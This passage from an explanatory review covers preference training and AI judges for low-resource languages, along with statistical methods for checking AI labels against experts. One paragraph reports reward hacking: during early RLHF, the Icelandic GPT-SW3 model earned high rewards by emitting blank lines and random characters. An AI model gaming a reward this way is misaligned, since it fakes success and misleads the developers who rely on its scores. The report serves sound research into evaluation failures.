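
The four larger models improved overall and wrote Wolof at least as well as before. The smallest model got worse on both counts. It may have had too little capacity to learn from the English pairs without getting worse at Wolof, though different training settings might have prevented this. Much of the overall gain came from skills that don't depend on Wolof, such as following instructions, where the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.32 to 0.49.

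A step that needs no preference data sometimes worked as well. Averaging the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model with those of the original Qwen model raised its overall score from 0.40 to 0.47, and adding the preference stage before averaging left the score at 0.47. At 8 billion parameters, averaging alone gave 0.43, and both steps together gave 0.44. At 4 billion, however, averaging ruined the model's Wolof.

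These results don't show whether Wolof speakers noticed any benefit from the preference stage. The scores came from automatic measures and AI judges. Wolof speakers approved nearly all of the judge's scores in a separate check, but gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in writing are very small. The blind test with 12 Wolof-speaking annotators included only the finished 8-billion-parameter model, which combined every stage, so it didn't measure the effect of the preference stage separately.

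### Irish responses written to be good or bad

McInerney and colleagues made Irish preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between responses. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 English prompts with good answers and asked for two Irish versions of each answer, one natural and fluent, the other unhelpful, inaccurate, unidiomatic and awkward. They also asked for a very high contrast in the quality of the Irish. They used the intended good version as the preferred response.

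A native speaker then compared the two versions in random order and agreed with the intended label with a kappa of 0.978, or on about 99% of pairs if chance agreement was 50%. When the same speaker chose between the output of different AI models, neither the learner's ranking nor the AI judges' matched the speaker's. McInerney and colleagues conclude that AI can replace human annotators on less complex tasks, where the contrast is high.

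The two results are compatible because agreement depends on how far apart the responses are. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of about 4.5 points gives 99% agreement, while a gap of 0.5 points gives 62%. Near-perfect agreement on contrasting pairs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on close ones, such as the two replies to the friend in Waterford.

The bad versions also had several faults at once. A learner could reject one for being unhelpful without noticing that it was unidiomatic, and someone who knows no Irish might do the same using a machine translation. A reward model can likewise learn only to avoid unhelpful answers, and once it scores the good version 4.5 points higher, the pair has almost no further effect on training. Asking for a bad version with a single fault, such as *í* in place of *é*, would force the model to learn that distinction.

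The preferred responses may also have weaknesses, because they are Gemini's translations of English answers. A native speaker would choose a slightly stilted Irish translation over a terrible one, so the check shows only that the preferred response was better than the alternative. A model trained with DPO could learn the quirks of Gemini's translations along with what it was meant to learn.

McInerney and colleagues made their pairs for future training and haven't trained a model on them. The Slovene result suggests training on them could help remove gross errors from a model's Irish, but it is unknown whether it would make the Irish more natural.

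### Gains that shrink when people check them

Most of these projects rely on AI or automatic scores to show that training worked. Two studies also collected human judgments, which were less encouraging.

Whitehouse and colleagues used one of the judges they had trained on MENLO's native labels as a reward model to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge scored the responses in pairs, and each response's reward was its average score. The researchers left out prompts about local facts, which the judge handled badly. They compared the model's responses before and after training. The table shows the results for the ten languages in which native speakers also judged the responses.

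| | Native speakers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model better | 55.7% | 69.7% |
| Original model better | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Tie | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| Average gain on the 5-point scale | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Native speakers did see an improvement, so a model can learn something people value from a trained AI judge. But the AI judge overstated the gain by 0.5 points (0.6 in the paper's introduction). It also missed most of the failures, preferring the original response in fewer than a tenth of cases, while native speakers preferred it in more than a third. Gains measured by untrained AI judges across all 47 language varieties were even larger, up to 1.16 points with GPT-4.1.

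Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges favour an exaggerated version of native style. For example, if the judge used for training rewarded excessive local expressions, the model would learn to produce them, and another AI judge with the same bias would score this as an improvement. The AI judge in the table was trained on the same native labels as the reward model, so the two are more likely to share biases. The ten languages were among the better-resourced ones, including English, German and French, so the gap might be wider in languages with fewer resources.

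In the other study, *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) built the training pairs from summaries by the model with the highest ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Legal experts ranked the finished models but didn't label the training pairs, so the study doesn't show what training on real expert preferences can do.

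The researchers tested GPT-SW3, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on Nordic languages, and Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained both on court rulings and lawyers' summaries. An attorney then ranked the summaries of 25 rulings and scored them from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average rank | Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
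| GPT-SW3, no preference training | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, no preference training | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 |

Preference training improved legal accuracy only for Llama 2, and it didn't improve the Icelandic of either model. RLHF barely changed GPT-SW3, and DPO made it clearly worse. Human summaries scored 4.96 for Icelandic and 4.8 for accuracy, far above every model. GPT-SW3, the smaller Nordic model, wrote better Icelandic than Llama 2 in every version, which again suggests that fluency comes mainly from the base model.

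In early attempts at RLHF, GPT-SW3 learned to earn high rewards with blank lines and random characters. The researchers noticed this and stabilised the training by rescaling the rewards. The failure of DPO was harder to see because the method raised GPT-SW3's ROUGE score from 0.28 to 0.34, the highest of all the models. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have released the DPO model, but the attorney ranked it last. Two other legal experts ranked the models on five of the rulings and placed it fourth of five.

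## Validating a substitute: statistics and published practice

An attorney read summaries of only 25 court rulings and found that the Icelandic model with the best ROUGE score was the worst one. A small expert check can therefore be very informative, but it can also be too small to answer the project's question. The right size depends on how accurate the substitute has to be and how the project will use the labels.

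### How accurate a substitute has to be

The reference point for judging a substitute is how often two experts agree with each other, so a project needs at least two experts to label some of the same pairs. James warns that no threshold for kappa or alpha is universally accepted, and cites work that advises against treating human agreement as a strict upper limit. For instance, AI judges of Chinese answers agreed with students more often than the students agreed with each other.

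A project that only needs to rank models can tolerate many errors if they are random. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated a judge for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

Consistent errors can ruin a ranking even when the judge is much more accurate. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to mark the ten best models, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. This can happen when a judge is wrong about the questions that separate a good model from a better one, because the better model then loses a point for each extra right answer. An Irish-language model that switched from the literal *moilligh síos* to *maolaigh ar do luas* could similarly lose points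 if the judge preferred literal translations.

Training also tolerates random errors, as long as the substitute is right more than half the time on every kind of pair. Safety decisions tolerate far fewer errors. Suppose a substitute decides which medical answers a chatbot may give, and an expert checks 300 of the approved answers and finds none dangerous. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% interval for the true rate of dangerous answers runs from zero to 3/300, so up to 1% of the approved answers could still be dangerous.

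### What 200 expert labels can show

Suppose an expert labels 200 randomly chosen pairs and the substitute agrees on 160 of them. That is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.6, give or take 0.11. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

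These margins apply to the whole sample, and they get much wider for any part of it:

| Part of the sample | Pairs | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 200 | 5.5 points |
| One of three dialects | 67 | 10 points |
| Pairs that differ mainly in wording, if they are a tenth of the total | 20 | 18 points |
| One of four topics in one of three dialects | 17 | 19 points |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups, but a more exact one wouldn't help much, because 17 pairs are too few to tell a good judge of health questions in Munster Irish from a mediocre one.

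Even the full sample may be too small to show whether the substitute is as good as another expert. Suppose two experts agreed on 84% of a separate sample of 200 pairs, four points more than the substitute's agreement rate. That difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the substitute could be slightly better than an expert or clearly worse. Narrowing the margin to four points would take about 700 pairs in each sample.

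A project can get more out of 200 expert labels by sampling each type of pair separately. It might send the expert 100 random content pairs and 100 random wording pairs, and find 88% agreement on the first group and 60% on the second. Each figure has a margin of error of less than ten percentage points. If wording pairs make up a tenth of the full dataset, estimated overall agreement is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%. Averaging the 200 results would give 74%, because wording pairs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the dataset.

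### Correcting an AI's average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's replies beat the old model's. An AI judge labels 5,000 pairs and says that the new model wins 60% of them. Experts and the AI both label another 200 pairs, chosen at random from the same source. On those, the AI gives the new model 61% and the experts give it 52%. The AI has overrated the new model by nine points, so the developer subtracts nine points from its figure for the large set:

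corrected win rate = 60% + (52% − 61%) = 51%

This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the large set for precision and the small one to measure the AI's bias. Here, correcting for that bias turns an apparent clear win into a near tie.

How much precision it adds depends on how often the AI and the experts disagree about individual pairs. The 200 shared labels might break down like this:

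| | Experts prefer the new model | Experts prefer the old model |
|---|---|---|
| AI prefers the new model | 93 | 29 |
| AI prefers the old model | 11 | 67 |

The developer could then estimate the win rate in four ways:

| Estimate | New model's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 AI labels alone | 60% | 1.4 points |
| 200 expert labels alone | 52% | 6.9 points |
| Corrected estimate | 51% | 6.2 points |
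| Weighted average of the corrected and expert estimates | 51.4% | 5.6 points |

The AI's own estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is almost certainly wrong because that margin covers only random error, not the AI's bias.

The weighted average in the last row protects against a bad judge. In a close contest, if the AI disagrees with experts on more than about a quarter of pairs, the plain correction gives a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone. The best AI judge of Indonesian answers, at 74% agreement, would be roughly at that threshold. Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the best weight, which in this example is 0.6 on the corrected estimate. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the expert labels alone.

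Another approach starts from how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Here the AI recognised 93 of the new model's 104 wins and wrongly gave it 29 of its 96 losses. If w is the true win rate in the large set, then

60% = (93/104) × w + (29/96) × (1 − w)

and w is 50.3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate version of this idea, in which the error rates can differ between kinds of output. That could suit a judge that is good on content and bad on wording, but experts would have to label enough pairs of each kind to measure the rates.

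All these methods correct an average but don't identify which of the 5,000 labels are wrong, so a developer who trained a model on those labels would still train it on the AI's mistakes. The correction also applies only to the models in the comparison. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly from one model to the next, so a developer evaluating ten models would need a new set of expert labels for each.

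### How many expert labels an AI can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what such corrections can achieve. It covers yes-or-no results, such as wins and losses, and any method whose estimates are right on average. However many AI labels there are, each expert label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. In the example above, ρ is 0.61 and the limit is 1.6. The 200 expert labels could therefore do the work of at most about 316, even if the AI labelled millions of pairs.

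Their best-known result is that the limit is often no higher than 2. This holds when the AI agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly, and an AI judge marks 80% of its answers correctly. Experts would then have to mark at least half as many answers as they would without the AI. This is common when developers test a new model that may be better than any available judge.

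The condition fits preference data less well. There the model's score is its win rate, and in a close contest that is about 50%, which is lower than a decent judge's agreement with experts. The factor-of-two limit then doesn't apply, but the formula still does. If the AI and the experts each choose the new model half the time, ρ is the same as kappa, which gives these limits:

| Agreement with experts | Kappa | Most that one expert label can be worth |
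|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 labels |

If there had been no ties, GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 with native speakers of ten Indian languages would correspond to a limit of about 1.3. A project with a similar judge might find it simpler to ask its experts for a third more labels and leave the AI out.

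Results in English were somewhat better but still modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4 as a judge of six models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that experts had also judged. The limit came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, the limit was usually well below 2 and exceeded it only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

An AI judge can save more when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Checking whether a reply is in Irish is far easier than writing good Irish, so an AI could probably do most of that checking, but choosing between two fluent replies may be no easier than writing one.

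The proofs don't depend on the judge being an AI. Dorner and colleagues mention poorly instructed crowdworkers, and the same reasoning would apply to language learners. A high raw agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed, because a judge that always picks the likelier winner can agree with experts often without adding any information.

### Testing whether an AI can replace an annotator

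A developer may want a yes-or-no answer about whether an AI can do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the AI with each member of a group of people:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and so does the AI. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough, and 30 is the minimum for the standard version.
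2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the other people agree with the AI and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. The AI scores a point if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person scores a point if hers is at least as high as the AI's. If they are equal, both score.
4. A statistical test checks whether the AI's average score is higher than the person's score minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
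5. The researchers repeat this for each person and adjust the results for having run several tests.
6. The AI passes if it beats at least half the people.

Suppose three experts label 100 pairs, and we compare the first expert with the AI on how well each matches the other two. They match equally well on 80 pairs, the expert does better on 15, and the AI does better on 5. Ties count for both, so the expert scores 95% and the AI scores 85%. The 10-point gap is well within the allowance of 20 points, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.012. If the results for the other two experts are similar, the AI passes. With the same proportions but only 50 pairs, it would fail because the sample would be too small to rule out a gap of more than 20 points.

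The AI in this example passes even though the expert did better three times as often. That may be acceptable in exchange for cheap labels if the AI's mistakes are random, but the test doesn't check whether they are. For example, Judge B, the imaginary AI, is nearly always right about content and usually wrong about wording. In a random sample of 100 pairs, about ten might differ mainly in wording. If Judge B lost to the expert on eight of those and matched her on everything else, the gap would be only eight points and Judge B would pass easily.

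Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect of quality separately. When they did this on a set of news summaries, most AI models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the article, even though the summaries were in English. A project that cares about natural wording would need to run the test on a sample of at least 50 wording pairs.

On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one AI passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most similar to preference labelling, in which experts chose the better of two conversations or called a tie. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models of that generation, so newer ones might pass.

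A judge can also pass the test without assessing the items. In the news summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so an AI that always gave the top score would tie with them on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. In preference data, showing the two responses in random order prevents the simplest form of this problem, in which a judge passes by always choosing the response in the same position.

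Some researchers already use the test to justify AI judges. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. With ε at 0.15, one Gemini model beat two of the three students and another beat all three. The samples are small, but a low-resource project could collect as many labels if it could find three experts.

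### When three experts can't label the same pairs

Many projects have only one expert. For them, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the expert's labels as correct and recruiting non-experts to label the same items. The test is then whether the AI agrees with the expert at least nearly as often as the non-experts do.

This matches the choice many low-resource projects face between an AI and learners. An Irish project could have its native-speaker expert label 100 pairs, give the same pairs to three learners and an AI, and use whichever agreed with the expert more often. But the winner may still not be good enough. The learner in McInerney and colleagues' test agreed with the native speaker about as often as chance would produce, and an AI could beat that and still be wrong on 40% of pairs. With a single expert, the project also can't measure how often experts agree with each other, so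 it has no expert baseline to compare either result against.

Other projects have many annotators who each label only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, far too few per person for the test to work. The researchers instead used a simpler measure, the share of cases in which the AI matched the rest of the group at least as well as the left-out annotator did.

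*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for those labels, replaces one label per item with the AI's and calculates alpha again. By default, the AI passes if it increases disagreement by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. If alpha for the human labels is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

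About 100 items are often enough for this test too. Omar and colleagues tried 18 AI models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. A team that tries several prompts should check the best one on new items, because it may have passed by luck.

Both tests need several people to label each item, so neither would work on data like the French government's compar:IA votes, where only one person votes on each pair of answers. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when the human labelers' alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for an AI to preserve.

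Passing either test means the AI is a reasonable replacement for a typical member of the group that labelled the sample. If the group consists of learners, the AI may be no better than a learner.

### What published studies check

Few studies of AI judges in low-resource languages validate the judges this thoroughly. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research, as of November 2025. They found 650 papers that mentioned AI judges in the title or abstract. Only 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of those used an AI to evaluate outputs.

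| How the paper checked its AI judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human or other reference labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| No direct check | 8 |

Three of the eight papers without a check used AI to judge text in low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to score Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities. Another had three AI models score answers in Yoruba. The third treated an AI's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili.

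Some of the 23 papers in the top row aren't reassuring either. One built a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with people's ratings only in English, probably because English ratings already existed. That comparison is weak evidence of how well the judge works in the other four languages. Another, which covered summaries in 37 languages, compared GPT-4o with people, but the kappa for summary quality was only 0.03, which is close to chance. The survey still counts this paper as validated because the researchers made the comparison.

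The 33 papers gave little coverage to low-resource languages. Doğruöz and colleagues classed languages by how much labelled data each had in 2020. By that measure, 19 papers included at least one low-resource language, but such languages made up at least half of those studied in only eight papers, six of which focused mainly on South Asia. No paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific. Ten papers used GPT models as their only judges, so a weakness of those models in a particular language could affect many results.

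The survey recommends four things:

- **Validate the judge in every language where it is used.** Strong results in English aren't a substitute.
- **Keep people involved.** They should evaluate at least a small part of the data, and researchers should report margins of error and describe the evaluators' language skills and expertise.
- **Check whether an older automatic measure works as well.** Measures that compare text with a reference can, for example, catch output in the wrong variety of a language.
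- **Look beyond the language itself.** A judge may know a language well but not its culture, or not the law or medicine that the text is about.

The third recommendation needs some caution because ROUGE was such a poor guide to the Icelandic legal summaries, but Doğruöz and colleagues recommend using such measures alongside AI judges, not alone. They also provide a checklist for authors and reviewers, which covers whether the researchers validated the judge in each language, used more than one judge and documented how they chose the human evaluators. It doesn't set a number of items to check or a result that would be good enough, so a project would have to work these out with calculations like the ones above.

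Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed the use of AI models to evaluate outputs and excluded papers that used AI only as an annotator, so their counts don't show how often developers validate AI-made preference labels. They expect evaluation and annotation to become harder to tell apart, because researchers often turn AI labels into benchmarks for other models. The risks still differ, because bad training labels change how the model writes, whereas a later study can correct a misleading evaluation score.

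### The cost of checking

Validation takes some of the expert time that the substitute was supposed to save. If three experts label 100 pairs each, they produce 300 labels. That is little extra work for a project that needs 30,000 labels, but a project that needs only 500 might as well have the experts label everything.

In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that this shortage is getting worse because developers can produce new models much faster than communities can produce qualified evaluators. Judging open-ended text takes cultural knowledge as well as literacy, and communities often do the work without fair pay, recognition or control over the resulting models. Marivate, who works on African languages, describes the paper as a critical review of selected studies, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

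A shared set of a few hundred pairs, labelled by several experts in a language, would let every developer test a new judge without recruiting anyone. But if the set became public, its pairs could end up in a judge's training data, and the judge might do better on them than on new pairs. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected some of their results. The community could keep part of the set private and run the tests itself, which would also give it some of the control that Marivate calls for.

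### One standard for a divided community

More fundamentally, a fixed expert standard assumes there is one right answer. Suppose five Irish experts compare pairs of replies that differ only in dialect, and on every pair three prefer the Connacht form and two prefer the Ulster one. A majority vote would record a preference for Connacht each time, and a model trained on those labels would learn to avoid Ulster forms, even though 40% of the experts prefer them.

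The alternative annotator test wouldn't detect this. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their scoring always predicts the majority vote. An AI that chose the Connacht form every time would therefore get a perfect score. Omar and colleagues also warn that an AI can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators.

Researchers can adapt the tests to account for such groups. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from minorities, or to items on which one person objects. This suits hate speech, where the person who objects may be the only one who recognises the insult. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group. Testing three Irish dialects this way, with three experts per dialect each labelling 100 pairs, would take nine experts and 900 labels instead of three experts and 300 labels. Researchers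 could perhaps find that many experts for Irish, but not for many smaller languages.

A cheaper step is to record each expert's dialect and keep every label instead of only the majority's choice. The developer can then see whether disagreements follow dialect or are noise, and may be able to train the model to answer in the user's dialect. James cites research in which a system learned better when its training modelled who gave each label.

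None of this settles who should count as an expert. Marivate sees that as a question of power, because whoever chooses the evaluators also decides whose knowledge counts as correct. He argues that speakers should share ownership of the evaluation instead of just supplying labels. Connacht and Ulster speakers might still disagree, but shared ownership would let them decide whether a chatbot should use one form, both, or whichever the user writes in. A developer could then validate a substitute against that decision.
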